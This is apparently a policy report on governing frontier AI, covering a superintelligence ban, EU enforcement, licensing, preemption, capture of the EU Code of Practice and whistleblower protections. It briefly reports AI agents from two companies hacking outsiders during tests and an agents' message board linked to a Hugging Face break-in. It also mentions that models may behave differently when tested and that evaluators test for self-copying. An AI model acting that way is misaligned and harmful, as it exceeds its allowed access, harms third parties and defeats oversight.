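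The hard part of such a ban is defining which systems it covers. According to a summary quoted in WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026), the proposal covers systems that can "match or exceed human cognitive performance and capabilities", or that could dominate humans, for example by overthrowing the US government. The summary does not specify which humans or which tasks. Current models already outperform most people at mathematics and programming, so a broad reading could outlaw products that millions of people use. A narrow reading would cover only systems that beat people at everything, so a dangerous system that was poor at some physical task would escape the ban.

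Under a ban on superintelligent systems, officials would still have to examine each model near the threshold and decide whether the ban covered it. A ban would therefore need much of the same administration as licensing, but no company could win an exemption by promising benefits. The case for a ban depends on whether anyone can show that a superintelligent system is controllable. If that evidence appeared, Congress could repeal a "permanent" ban like any other statute.

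### What Europe can do now

The EU does not require developers to get permission before training or selling a general-purpose model, but they must notify the European Commission within two weeks if the model crosses the computation threshold. Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to act against violations, for example by withdrawing a model from the EU market or fining its developer. A company with €50 billion in worldwide turnover could be fined up to €1.5 billion. Withdrawal is a limited remedy because the model can keep running outside the EU, in California for example.

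On December 4, Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month, after both companies disclosed that their agents hacked outsiders during tests. The Next Web had reported in October that some lawyers thought a research exemption excluded such testing from the law.

The AI Act excludes research, testing and development that take place before a model goes on the market. Read literally, this exclusion covers a hacking exercise with an unreleased model, whatever the model does during it. The Commission could argue that the Act still applies, because the exclusion does not extend to testing in real-world conditions and because the Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess systemic risks that may stem from the models' development, as well as from their sale or use.

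Neither passage settles the matter. The Act defines real-world testing as something a developer does intentionally, but these companies believed their tests were contained. The duty to assess risks from development may also begin only once the model is on the market. The Commission has a stronger case with models that were already on the market, since the exclusion covers only what happens before then. If the lawyers are right about models not yet on the market, Europe's powers begin after the stage when outsiders can least easily observe a model, and legislators would have to extend them.

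### Lessons from drugs and reactors

US drug and nuclear regulators have run licensing systems for decades, and in both fields the applicant has to prove its case.

| | New drugs | Nuclear reactors |
|---|---|---|
| What the applicant must show | Safety, and substantial evidence from controlled studies that the drug works | Reasonable assurance that the plant will adequately protect the public |
| Cost | Around $1 billion or more per approved drug, counting failures | NuScale, which designs small reactors, spent about $500 million preparing its first design application |
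| Time | Years of trials, then usually 6 to 12 months of review | About three and a half years to review NuScale's design |

AI developers could afford such sums, but a review of three and a half years would outlast several generations of models. Even a ten-month review would keep a model off the market until a better one had replaced it, so an AI regulator would have to finish its reviews in weeks. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) did become much faster after 1992, when Congress let it charge companies fees and use the money to hire more reviewers.

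The FDA's history is also relevant to what should happen when a regulator misses a deadline. Before 1962, a company could sell a new drug if the agency had not objected within a set period, initially 60 days. When a company applied in 1960 to sell the sedative thalidomide, the reviewer Frances Kelsey delayed the application by repeatedly asking for more data, which restarted the review period. The drug caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies abroad and very few in the United States. Congress then required companies to get the agency's explicit approval before selling a new drug.

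Representative Josh Gottheimer's American AI Security Act would return to something like the older rule. The National Security Agency would have 30 days to review a model, with the option of 30 more. A company would generally have to follow the agency's recommendations before releasing the model, but MeriTalk reports that it could go ahead if the government missed its deadline. Public safety would then depend on individual reviewers being as persistent as Kelsey was.

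The harm licensing does by delaying good products is easy to overlook. A regulator that approves a harmful drug faces hearings and headlines, while the patients who die waiting for a good one mostly go unnoticed. In the 1980s, people with AIDS protested that the FDA's caution was killing them, and the agency created faster routes to approval. An AI regulator would face the same pressure to delay. Delaying ordinary products would do real damage, which is a reason to require licenses only for the few models that could cause a catastrophe.

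The comparison with drugs and nuclear reactors is weakest on evidence of safety. A drug company can count side effects among thousands of volunteers, and the drug does not behave differently because it is being tested, as an AI model might. Engineers can calculate how a reactor's pipes and pumps will fail, but nobody can yet do this for a model's behaviour. Until the science improves, putting the burden of proof on AI developers will therefore lead to either many refusals or a low standard of proof.

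### Incumbents, rivals and politicians

Startups object that licensing protects the companies that can afford it. Freedom Bunker reports that Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, argued in a reply to Amodei that regulating frontier laboratories lets incumbents with large legal teams write the rules and shut others out. Hot Air adds that many AI safety organisations have financial or personal ties to Anthropic, and that outside checks might therefore give its associates power over its competitors.

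The cost of a review doesn't have to keep out new companies. A $50 million review is 0.5% of the $10 billion threshold for the FRONTIER Act's top tier, and a startup that adapts existing models would pay nothing. But licensing the company itself would be much harder on newcomers. Representative Pramila Jayapal's framework, described in Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026), would require AI companies worth $1 billion or more to get a charter from Congress. Smaller companies would need one from a new authority, so a startup would need permission to operate before it had built anything dangerous.

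The suspicion about Anthropic's motives is harder to assess, because the company has pushed for both stricter and looser regulation. According to *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026), lawmakers had a draft bill from Anthropic in October, six weeks before Amodei's outline, that arguably would have made it even harder to stop a dangerous release. A company that wanted heavy regulation to crush its rivals would probably not have circulated that draft. But the episode is also a good reason for Congress to write its own text, and for a regulator to choose evaluators without ties to any developer.

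Foreign competition is a more serious difficulty. Amodei puts the US lead over Chinese models at rarely more than 6 to 12 months. If the lead were nine months and Chinese developers kept up their pace, three successive 90-day holds would use it up. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) reply in *How to pace the US frontier* that Chinese developers would slow down too, because they train their models partly on the output of American ones and because the methods and weights they could steal would be less advanced. That is plausible, but nobody knows how much they would slow down. The argument is strongest if the weights are also better protected during a hold, since delaying a model achieves nothing if its weights are then stolen.

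Unpredictable regulation may drive customers to foreign models faster than strict regulation. Five Democratic senators, including Schiff, complained in August that the administration's "black-box" restrictions encouraged companies to adopt Chinese models, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Democrats Seek Answers on White House AI Model Oversight*. They wanted a statute so that customers would know the rules in advance.

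A government that can stop models could use that power to punish companies. Le Pogam calls the regulator the single point of failure in Amodei's plan, and the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic after their dispute over autonomous weapons is a concrete example of the worry. The July FRONTIER text has useful protections: stated reasons, expiry dates, a burden of proof on the Secretary, and reports to Congress. It would also make emergency orders the only way for a federal official to restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk. An official could get around this limit by giving another reason, such as foreign access, so the courts would need to look at what an order does as well as what it is called. One commenter on *RTFB on the New Proposed CAIP AI Bill*, a discussion of an earlier licensing proposal, suggested leaving the technical merits to experts and having judges check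 that the process was fair, which seems sensible.

Officials can also misuse these powers by failing to use them. President Trump has called the claim that AI will take over and destroy the world a "hoax", and a Commerce Secretary who works for him might never sign an emergency order. Licensing is less vulnerable to inaction, because a model stays off the market until somebody approves it. But a politically controlled regulator could approve a favoured company's model too easily. Giving the regulator's head a fixed term and requiring the regulator to publish its reasons for approvals would make that harder.

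The objection that the evidence is weak applies to every power except a blanket ban. Khan points out that the evaluation methods mandatory testing would rely on do not yet exist. Suppose companies submit 20 models a year and one is dangerous. A test that flags 80% of dangerous models and 10% of safe ones would flag an average of 0.8 dangerous models and 1.9 safe ones a year. If regulators held back every flagged model, about 70% of those held back would be safe. The test would also miss a dangerous model about once every five years.

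Those numbers are a reasonable basis for short holds but a poor one for permanent refusals. If each hold lasts 60 days while evaluators run better tests, the policy would wrongly delay about two model launches a year and still catch most of the dangerous models. Governments should have emergency powers as well as licensing because the test will miss some dangerous models.

### Where the bills leave the states

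Supporters of preemption want one set of rules for the whole country. The July FRONTIER text came closest to that, and the newer bills are further from it.

| Bill | Effect on state law |
|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, July text | Bars new state duties on frontier transparency, audits and incident reporting |
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Overrides only weaker state laws |
| MONITOR Act | Leaves stronger state laws in force |
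| SAFE AI Act draft | Leaves stronger state laws in force |

Americans for Responsible Innovation objected that preemption in the July text would start immediately and never expire, while the private verifiers meant to replace state oversight would take years to establish. The revised text addresses most of these objections. It would also add disclosure and audit requirements for recursive self-improvement, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). The sponsors of the SAFE AI Act call it "a floor – not a ceiling" in a statement from the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs. Representative Ted Lieu, who co-sponsors the AI Kill Switch Act, would reject any bill that makes federal standards a ceiling. thezvi notes that Amodei also opposes broad preemption.

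States could act first, because the president has repeatedly rejected more AI regulation and could veto a federal bill. From January, Democrats will hold at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. If every member votes, overriding a veto takes 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, so Democrats would need the support of up to 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate.

Wiblin argues in *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI* that the state's governor and legislature broadly agree. Governor Gavin Newsom has recommended powers to order an emergency shutdown and to cap the computing power a company devotes to AI research done by AI. Legislators return on December 7. Wiblin adds that companies could not move all their researchers out of the state within months, and that a court challenge is a bigger threat to the plan than preemption. Even the July FRONTIER text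 might have left a state shutdown power in place, since its preemption clause does not mention emergency orders.

If federal law set only a minimum standard, California could order a company to shut down a model that the federal government had approved. If the state were wrong, customers across the country would lose a safe product. State orders should therefore have the same time limits as federal ones and be subject to the same court review.

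## What happens when companies, experts and civil society write the rules together?

A regulator that can stop a model still needs detailed rules for deciding which models to stop, and legislators lack the time and knowledge to write them all. Under co-regulation, companies and others help write these rules. The European Commission has twice brought companies, experts and civil society groups together to draft rules for AI. An expert group wrote ethics guidelines in 2018 and 2019, and about a thousand participants contributed to the Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI in 2024 and 2025.

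### Why co-regulation invites capture

According to *Regulatory Theory*, an essay collection, the Australian criminologist John Braithwaite argued in 1982 for "enforced self-regulation", in which businesses do much of the regulatory work while the state keeps the central role in setting, monitoring and enforcing norms.

EU product law works in a similar way, as the law professor Martin Ebers explains in Verfassungsblog's *When Guidance Becomes Overreach* (2025). Legislators set essential requirements, and two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, turn them into technical standards. A company that follows an approved standard gets a "presumption of conformity": officials treat it as complying with the law unless they can show otherwise. A company may use another method if it can prove that the method is good enough, but most find it cheaper to follow the standard. The people who write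 the standard therefore decide much of what the law means in practice.

Companies have to be involved because they know the most about their models. The legal scholar Reiss (2012) argues that close ties with industry can improve compliance and help a regulator avoid harmful side effects. On this view, it takes evidence to determine whether such ties serve the public in a particular case, and calling an agency "captured" doesn't settle the question.

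Regulatory capture occurs when a regulator's decisions shift toward the interests of the industry it regulates. *Democracy and Industry Capture of the Executive* traces the theory to a 1971 article by the economist George Stigler, who observed that state power is a potential resource or threat to every industry. Each industry therefore has a reason to try to influence how that power is used, usually a much stronger one than its opponents have.

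Suppose a safety rule would cost ten companies €10 million each and be worth 50 cents to each of the EU's 450 million people. Its benefits would total €225 million and its costs €100 million, so it ought to pass. But a company with €10 million at stake can afford a lobbyist, while nobody will spend an afternoon campaigning for 50 cents. The imbalance remains even with existential risk, where everyone has everything at stake, because one person's letter to an official changes the odds so little that few people will write it.

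Capture rarely involves bribery. For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), Kevin Wei and three colleagues interviewed 17 experts on American AI policy. Fifteen described agenda-setting, in which companies influence which problems officials work on. Thirteen mentioned advocacy, ten mentioned industry's influence over academic research, and nine mentioned companies' control of information. The experts worried mostly about weak regulation or none. The interviews record what experts perceived, so they can't show how often companies succeeded, but they give reason to examine what happens before anyone starts drafting rules.

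### A third party at the table

In *Tripartism*, an article first published in 1991, Braithwaite and the legal scholar Ian Ayres proposed a remedy for a dilemma in regulation. When the same officials and company staff deal with each other for years and have some freedom to compromise, they cooperate more, but capture and corruption also become more likely. The usual safeguards are to limit officials' discretion, make one agency responsible for several industries, and rotate staff, but these also make cooperation harder. For example, an inspector who moves on after two years forms fewer friendships at the company but also learns less about where to look for problems.

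Ayres and Braithwaite would keep the relationship between the regulator and the company but add a third party. Under tripartism, a public interest group has access to all the information the regulator has, takes part in the regulator's negotiations with the company, and has the same standing as the regulator to take the company to court.

Suppose a developer asks to skip an expensive test of whether its new model can copy itself, arguing that the model closely resembles the last one. An official who wants to stay on good terms with the company agrees. Under tripartism, a civil society group has read the same file, can object in the meeting, and can sue if the official gives way for no good reason. The company now has to persuade both the official and the group. If it had a 30% chance of persuading each, and the two decided independently, it would have a 9% chance of persuading both.

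Ayres and Braithwaite also conclude that some capture is desirable. If the test is pointless, everyone benefits when the official drops it, and a group that has seen the evidence can let the decision stand.

The public interest group can be captured as well. Ayres and Braithwaite wanted its position to be contestable, so that a rival group could replace it. *Self‐interest and responsive regulation* argues that Ayres and Braithwaite naively underestimate the subtle influence of interest groups, and that giving public interest groups regulatory powers is therefore unlikely to serve the general welfare.

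Frontier AI makes tripartism harder to apply because some of the information is dangerous. A regulator can't give every campaign group the results of tests of whether a model can help someone make biological weapons. It could give security clearances to two or three organisations, but a company would find it easier to win over three organisations than thirty. Still, much of what a watchdog needs, such as the reasons for waiving a test, contains no weapon designs.

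### The ethics group and its red lines

In 2018 the Commission set up a High-Level Expert Group on AI with 52 members. In *No red lines*, Klöver and Fanta counted 23 members from companies such as Google, IBM and Airbus. Lobby associations brought the total to 26, half the group. Only four members were experts in ethics, while ten represented consumer protection and civil rights organisations. Ursula Pachl, who represented the European consumer organisation BEUC, pointed out that the software company SAP had links to three members, including the chairman, and that the group had no academic expert on data protection.

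The philosopher Thomas Metzinger and Urs Bergmann, who developed algorithms for the online retailer Zalando, were responsible for drafting "red lines", uses of AI that Europe should never allow. After several workshops, they proposed ruling out research on autonomous weapons, state scoring of citizens, automated identification of people by their faces, and AI systems that hide what they are. Metzinger says industry members then pressed to delete the term "red lines" from the whole document. Pachl named Cecilia Bonefeld-Dahl, head of the lobby association Digitaleurope, as one of those who got it removed. The version published in April 2019 refers to "tensions" between principles, which developers should weigh and document.

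Bonefeld-Dahl declined to comment, so this account comes mostly from people who lost the argument. It is still fairly credible, because two members told similar stories and the published text contains no red lines. Industry was also less united than the headcount suggests, since Bergmann worked for a company. One could reasonably argue against red lines on the grounds that 52 appointed experts had no mandate to decide what Europeans may never do.

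Industry capture is a weaker explanation for what happened to the passage on long-term risk. Metzinger and others had written about systems that might become intelligent enough to act independently, or develop consciousness or a morality of their own. Metzinger thought this very unlikely but wanted the guidelines to mention it. According to Klöver and Fanta, the ethicist Virginia Dignum and the philosopher Luciano Floridi were the members who threatened to withdraw over the passage. Only a footnote remained, recording that some members took such risks seriously and many others considered them unrealistic.

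Experts disagreed about existential risk, as they still do, and this is a simpler explanation than industry influence. One could suspect some of that here as well, since Floridi had recently been willing to advise Google on ethics. When a group needs all its members to sign a text, anyone whose departure would be embarrassing has something close to a veto. That tends to remove claims that some members find outlandish, which in 2019 included loss of control.

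In an article excerpted in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *"Ethics washing" made in Europe*, Metzinger called the European Commission's ethics guidelines a compromise "of which I am not proud" but the best in the world on the subject. He accused companies of "ethics washing", or prolonging ethical debate to postpone legislation. *The European Commission's Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (Häggström, 2019) largely agreed with him. Häggström had helped Metzinger with some text that was left out of the final version, so he was not a neutral observer either.

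The AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, counts partly against the charge of ethics washing. It bans social scoring and, with exceptions, police use of live facial recognition in public places. It also requires chatbots to disclose that they are machines. It does not restrict research on autonomous weapons, because it excludes military uses. Elected legislators thus put most of the deleted red lines into binding law in some form. If companies were using the guidelines to delay regulation, they delayed it by about five years.

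### How the Code came together

The AI Act's rules on general-purpose models are rather vague because legislators added them late, after ChatGPT appeared. Formal standards would take years, so the Act provides for a Code of Practice that developers can follow in the meantime to show that they comply.

The Commission's AI Office invited participants in July 2024 and appointed 13 independent experts as chairs and vice-chairs of four working groups. The groups covered transparency and copyright, systemic risk assessment, technical safeguards, and companies' internal governance. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who leads the *International AI Safety Report*, chaired the group on technical safeguards.

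The chairs published drafts in November 2024, December 2024 and March 2025. After each draft, participants could comment in online meetings or in writing. They had two weeks for written comments, according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. The final version was due by May 2, 2025 but appeared on July 10, with three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published final version of General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence Code of Practice*.

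Counts of the participants vary. The Commission reported nearly 1,000 at the opening meeting in September 2024 and more than 1,000 a few months later. *Coded for Privileged Access*, an investigation by the campaign groups Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, refers to nearly 400 approved organisations. The figures are compatible if many organisations sent several people and some experts took part on their own.

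Companies that build general-purpose models, which the Act calls providers, had their own workshops with the chairs in addition to the ordinary meetings. The first took place on October 23, 2024, before there was a draft. Corporate Europe Observatory reports that 15 American companies made up nearly half the list for these workshops, which implies a little over 30 companies in total. That fits an estimate that providers were about 4% of participants, which Yann Padova and Sebastian Thess, lawyers at the firm Wilson Sonsini, gave in a piece for the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. The other shares come from European Partnership for Democracy's *Democracy and Electoral Processes*.

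| | Share of participants | Meetings with the chairs |
|---|---|---|
| Model providers | About 4% | Working groups, plus separate workshops throughout the drafting |
| Industry as a whole | Nearly half | Working groups |
| Civil society | 11% | Working groups, plus one workshop after the third draft |

Google complained to the Commission in January 2025 that other stakeholders heavily outweighed model developers. It was right by headcount, since civil society alone had almost three times as many participants. But the developers could talk directly with the people writing the text.

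### Too much company influence, or too little?

Corporate Europe Observatory, one of several critics of the process, thought companies had too much access. In the working groups, civil society participants had to submit questions in advance through an online tool, and the AI Office normally took up the ten with the most votes. Participants could not unmute themselves and could respond to speakers only with emojis.

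The Commission denied that anyone had received "structural favouring". Its spokesman, Thomas Regnier, told Kroet in *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice* that all participants had the same opportunity to engage through the same channels. This is hard to reconcile with the Commission's own web page, which says providers had workshops in addition to the meetings open to everyone.

A better defence is that the AI Act treats the two groups differently. Padova and Thess point out that the AI Office may invite providers to participate in drawing up a code, while other stakeholders may only "support the process". They wanted providers to have a larger role, partly because providers know how the technology works and partly because a code that providers ignored would be worthless. They also thought the chairs were too academic. Their warning about other participants trying to "hijack" the process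 is less persuasive, because a writers' association that wants strict copyright rules is pursuing its interests just as a company that wants loose ones is. Jimmy Farrell of the think tank Pour Demain saw the arrangement as a possible compromise, since the Act did not require the AI Office to include civil society.

Ebers's legal objection was that EU legislation sets out how standards bodies must work, but only one vague article in the AI Act covered how the Code should be written. He also thought the third draft went beyond the Act, for example by requiring outside evaluators to assess the riskiest models before release. The Commission may use a code to clarify a law, but not to add to it. This is a strong point about democracy, because if legislators decided against compulsory outside evaluation, a group of professors should not bring it back, however sensible it is.

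Ebers overstates how isolated the drafters were. He writes that they worked without input from the European Parliament or oversight from member states, but the Commission's timeline shows that the Parliament invited the chairs to a meeting in December 2024 and that the member states' AI Board was briefed several times. The standards procedure would not obviously have been fairer, and the Code's drafting was fairly open by comparison. Gardhouse and colleagues report that the committee writing the AI standards draws its members largely from industry, and that few academics or civil society groups take part, often because they lack the money or don't know that they can. A civil society organisation complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions, that the standards bodies do not have to name the individuals doing the work or publish minutes of their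 meetings. The Ombudsman opened an inquiry, which its *Annual Report 2025* describes.

The campaigners and the company-friendly lawyers were both concerned about the outside consultants the AI Office had hired to help run the process. These were Wavestone, Intellera and a Brussels think tank, the Centre for European Policy Studies. Padova and Thess said in November 2024 that it would be a problem if consultants screened participants' comments and drew conclusions from them. Insiders later told Corporate Europe Observatory that the consultants did review or summarise written comments. Wavestone had won a Microsoft "Partner of the Year" award in 2024 for deploying Microsoft's AI products in France. Intellera belonged to Accenture, which sells generative AI services. Google, Meta and Microsoft were paying members of the think tank.

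None of this proves that a consultant distorted anything. Christoph Demmke, a professor of public management, told the investigators that such ties are not automatically a conflict of interest but could be a political problem. But someone who condenses hundreds of comments into a few pages decides what the chairs notice, and outsiders cannot check the summary against the originals.

Kroet's *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code* reports that Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl complained to the Ombudsman about the consultants in May 2025. The complaint has had no visible effect. In May 2026, The Brussels Times' *Complaints to EU Ombudsman surge as AI chatbots reshape watchdog's role* listed three ongoing AI inquiries, none of them about the consultants. The Ombudsman may have rejected the complaint or closed it quietly. Even a ruling in the campaigners' favour would probably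 have come too late, because the Commission published the Code about two months after they complained.

The same two groups had more success with a different case. They and two others wrote to the Commission about the potential conflicts of interest of Jim Hagemann Snabe, its choice for AI envoy. In September 2026 the Ombudsman opened an inquiry into the appointment, according to *TI EU welcomes EU Ombudsman inquiry into Commission AI envoy appointment* (Engelbrecht-Bogdanov, 2026).

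### What happened to the list of risks

The Code's most important list names the systemic risks that every signatory must assess and reduce. If the companies captured the process, the effects should appear in that list.

| | First draft | Second draft | Third draft | Final Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | Listed | Mandatory, as "loss of human oversight" | Mandatory | Mandatory |
| Large-scale discrimination | Listed | Mandatory, if illegal | Optional | Not on the mandatory list |

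The second draft introduced the split between mandatory risks and a weaker, optional category of additional ones, which included risks to democracy and the environment. In lobby papers that Corporate Europe Observatory obtained, Google and Microsoft used identical words to ask the drafters to move large-scale illegal discrimination to the optional category. The drafters moved it in the third draft. The final Code has four mandatory risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. Developers must also look for other systemic risks, including risks to fundamental rights, but they largely judge for themselves which ones their models pose.

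The companies got their way, as the campaigners conclude, but it is less clear that lobbying was the reason. The AI Act's definition covers only risks "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of the most advanced models, and a less advanced model can discriminate against job applicants just as easily. The companies' request was self-interested, but it also followed the wording of the law, so the chairs might have made the same change without any lobbying.

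On that reading, the fault lies in the Act's definition of systemic risk. Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, argue that this definition is too narrow because it focuses on the abilities of single advanced models. In finance, where the concept comes from, systemic risk arises mainly from connections, as when one bank's failure brings down others. Similarly, if hundreds of employers and lenders rely on one biased model, its errors spread through all of them, even if its abilities are modest. Hacker and colleagues would judge a risk by four criteria: the scale of the damage, whether it harms people collectively, whether it could be irreversible, and how unpredictably it could spread. Loss of control could meet all four, and there would also be a good case for including large-scale discrimination.

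Companies may have influenced the definition before work on the Code began. According to Corporate Europe Observatory, the 36-hour final negotiation on the AI Act in December 2023 weakened most of the binding duties planned for general-purpose models and left important safeguards to a voluntary code. This is the agenda-setting that Wei's interviewees described. Legislators had settled what the Code could contain before a thousand people began writing it.

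Loss of control was mentioned in a footnote in 2019, and by 2025 it was a risk that companies had to address. Both the evidence and the people writing the rules had changed in between. Bengio was well known for taking the danger seriously, and several of the largest companies already tested for dangerous autonomy under their own safety frameworks, so they had to do little that was new. Those frameworks did not cover discrimination in the same way. The small added burden may also explain why the companies fought harder over other rules. An AI governance specialist at a nonprofit told Corporate Europe Observatory that industry had resisted outside evaluation, but that this was "nothing compared to what we have seen on copyright". Copyright rules threatened the supply of training data, which companies needed immediately.

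The final Code still requires outside evaluation, with exceptions, such as when a model is no riskier than one the company has already assessed. The copyright chapter weakened more visibly between the second and third drafts, when a duty to check other people's datasets for copyright problems became a duty to "make reasonable efforts to obtain adequate information". The Code turned out fairly well for people mainly worried about existential risk, but writers and victims of discrimination have more to complain about.

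### The power to refuse

The Code is voluntary, so the drafters had to write something the companies would sign. Meta called the second draft "regulatory overreach", and its chief lobbyist said the company would not sign without significant changes. Google also expressed doubts. In April 2025, the US mission to the EU wrote to the Commission, criticising the Code as too burdensome. A civil society representative told Corporate Europe Observatory that the Code would be "a joke" without the companies' signatures, so the drafters would concede enough to get them.

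How much the drafters had to concede depended on what a company faced if it refused to sign. A developer that doesn't sign is still bound by the AI Act and has to show in some other way that it complies. Suppose this would cost a company €50 million a year in extra tests, paperwork and legal risk. The company would sign a code only if following it cost less than that. The Commission could get a stricter code signed by making refusal more expensive, for example by investigating non-signatories more closely. It could also threaten to impose common rules, which the Act allows if the drafters fail to produce an adequate code in time.

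This threat was not very convincing in 2025. The Commission was trying to cut regulation, and its technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, had promised that the Code would add no "extra burden". The Commission's power to fine developers of general-purpose models was still a year away, so the companies could reasonably expect few consequences if they refused.

By August 2025 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had committed to the EU's AI code of practice and Meta had not, according to Chatham House's *The EU's new AI code of practice has its critics* (2025). Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. The European Partnership for Democracy objects that Meta could opt out "without consequence". The Code itself has no penalty for opting out, but companies can't ignore the law behind it without consequence, and staying out of the Code has become riskier now that the Commission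 can impose fines.

### What gave participants influence

The chairs had the most direct influence because they wrote the text. In the ethics group, the members shared the drafting, and two of them could remove the passage on long-term risk by threatening to leave. Nobody could do that to the Code. When Reporters Without Borders, a press freedom group, walked out, the drafting continued without it. Other civil society groups stayed because they feared the text would get even weaker if they left, although one representative worried that by staying they were rubber-stamping the process. A threat to leave works only when the others need that participant's name on the result, and the Code needed the names of companies.

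The timing of participants' access also mattered. Providers met the chairs before the first draft and in every round after it. Civil society groups had long asked for their own workshop but got one only after the third draft. By then, according to Dinah van der Geest of the rights group Article 19, officials told them that only minor changes were still possible. Time with the chairs in October 2024 was probably far more useful than time with them the following spring, because a draft is much easier to influence before its drafters have defended it in public.

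Civil society groups also had trouble finding out who else was taking part and what the companies were asking for. Nicole Pfister Fetz of the European Writers' Council asked for a full list of participants but never received it, so she wrote down the names she saw on screen and looked them up afterwards to find allies. Sources told Corporate Europe Observatory that participants never received the minutes of the provider workshops, despite a promise to share them. Groups cannot rebut company arguments they don't know about. Companies have good reasons to discuss some things in private, such as security weaknesses, but the AI Office could have published summaries without those details.

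Even open meetings favour organisations with more staff. Many civil society groups had only one or two people to follow four working groups, and the AI Office sometimes closed applications for speaking slots before it had shared the document under discussion. The third draft came nearly a month late and without warning. A company with a large policy department can handle such a delay, but a two-person office with other work may miss the deadline.

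By the standards of tripartism, civil society had little more than a seat at the table. It didn't see the information the regulator saw and gained no right to challenge the outcome in court. The easiest improvements would be to hold separate meetings with every group at the same stage, publish a record of each within days, and explain in writing why the drafters accepted or rejected each major proposal. Written explanations would be especially useful because they would show whether the drafters removed discrimination from the mandatory list for legal reasons or because two companies asked them to. Chatham House proposes that the AI Office and the Code's drafters publish a report on how the process worked and which meetings should be open.

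Once the chairs had finished the Code, elected politicians could do little to correct it. A member of the European Parliament noticed that it seems to exempt developers in some circumstances from recording the energy their models use, although the AI Act requires this. The Commission replied that it could judge only whether the Code as a whole was adequate. *Ombudswoman asks Commission for clarity on guidelines assisting AI Act implementation* reports that the European Ombudsman opened an inquiry into that reply. The inquiry was still under way in May 2026. If the Commission is right, a company needs to win an exemption only once, during the drafting, because rejecting the entire Code over one clause would be absurd. A better rule would let the Commission send individual clauses back to the chairs with reasons.

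The EU AI Act's Advisory Forum is a permanent body that brings together industry, start-ups, academia and civil society, and the Act requires a balance between commercial and non-commercial interests. It held its first meeting by early July 2026, according to Advertising Information Group's *AIG Newsletter 6 July 2026* (2026), almost a year after the Code was final. The Forum advises the Commission and the AI Board, and the Commission must consult it before asking for new standards, which gives civil society an earlier say than it had on the Code. But the Commission can ignore any opinion the Forum's members publish. The Forum also has no right to see what companies tell the AI Office, and it can't send a formal alert about a dangerous model as the Scientific Panel can.

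## How can employees, advocacy groups and the public have a say?

Very few of the people an AI catastrophe would harm will sit on a body like the EU's Advisory Forum. There are at least four reasons to give the rest some other part in regulation, and the best channel depends on the reason.

| Reason | What can go wrong without it | Channel that serves it best |
|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | A handful of officials and executives choose a risk for everyone | Elections, and citizens' assemblies that advise legislators |
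| Missing knowledge | Officials never hear that a company skipped a test | Protected reports from employees |
| Fairness | The people who bear the harm are not the ones who profit | Advocacy groups, and assembly places for those most affected |
| A check on power | An official lets a favoured company break the rules | Lawsuits, whistleblowers and seats on company boards |

A channel for participation that serves one purpose can be useless for another. An engineer can report a skipped test that a poll of 10,000 people would not reveal, but has no mandate to decide what risk the country should accept. Members of the public may also know relevant facts that technical experts don't. *Deliberating the algorithmic future* (2026) describes a jury of Brussels residents who considered an AI system for distributing electricity during shortages. An engineer could tell such a jury how much power each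 street uses, but a neighbour is more likely to know that somebody there depends on a breathing machine.

### What employees can safely report

Employees may see a danger long before officials do. Some OpenAI staff, for example, saw the agents' message board almost two months before the alert that exposed the Hugging Face break-in. Whistleblower laws forbid employers from punishing people who report such dangers, and let people sue if they are punished. But most American whistleblower laws cover reports of illegal conduct, and much of what worries AI researchers is legal.

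California's SB 53 protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. They may report a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, even if the company has broken no law. They can report it to the state Attorney General, a federal authority or a manager with power to investigate. If an employee later shows that the report contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway.

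New York's RAISE Act has no whistleblower protections. The EU's general whistleblower directive has covered reports of AI Act breaches since August 2026. Congress has passed no whistleblower law specific to AI, although Hendrix notes that the June draft behind the FRONTIER Act addressed the subject. Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53 and enters the House in January, wants federal protections too, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin sees signs that such protections might attract enough votes to override a veto.

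### The employees' letter and the OpenAI dismissals

On July 28, 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". It warned of a real risk that AI development would accelerate beyond people's ability to understand or control the resulting systems. It asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI development. The signatories wanted the ability to slow down but did not ask for a slowdown.

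The signatories worked at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta and included senior executives, according to *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026). A copy of the list from the first day has 1,134 signatories (akrolsmir, 2026, *Pacing the Frontier*). Nearly a quarter of them (267) signed anonymously, even though OpenAI and Anthropic soon endorsed the statement (thezvi, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*).

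Jasmine Wang, then a researcher at OpenAI, later put the number of signatories at almost 1,400 and guessed that this was 8% to 10% of all staff at frontier companies. The rest may have disagreed, been afraid to sign or never seen the letter. The letter is good evidence that many insiders are worried, but not of what the typical employee thinks.

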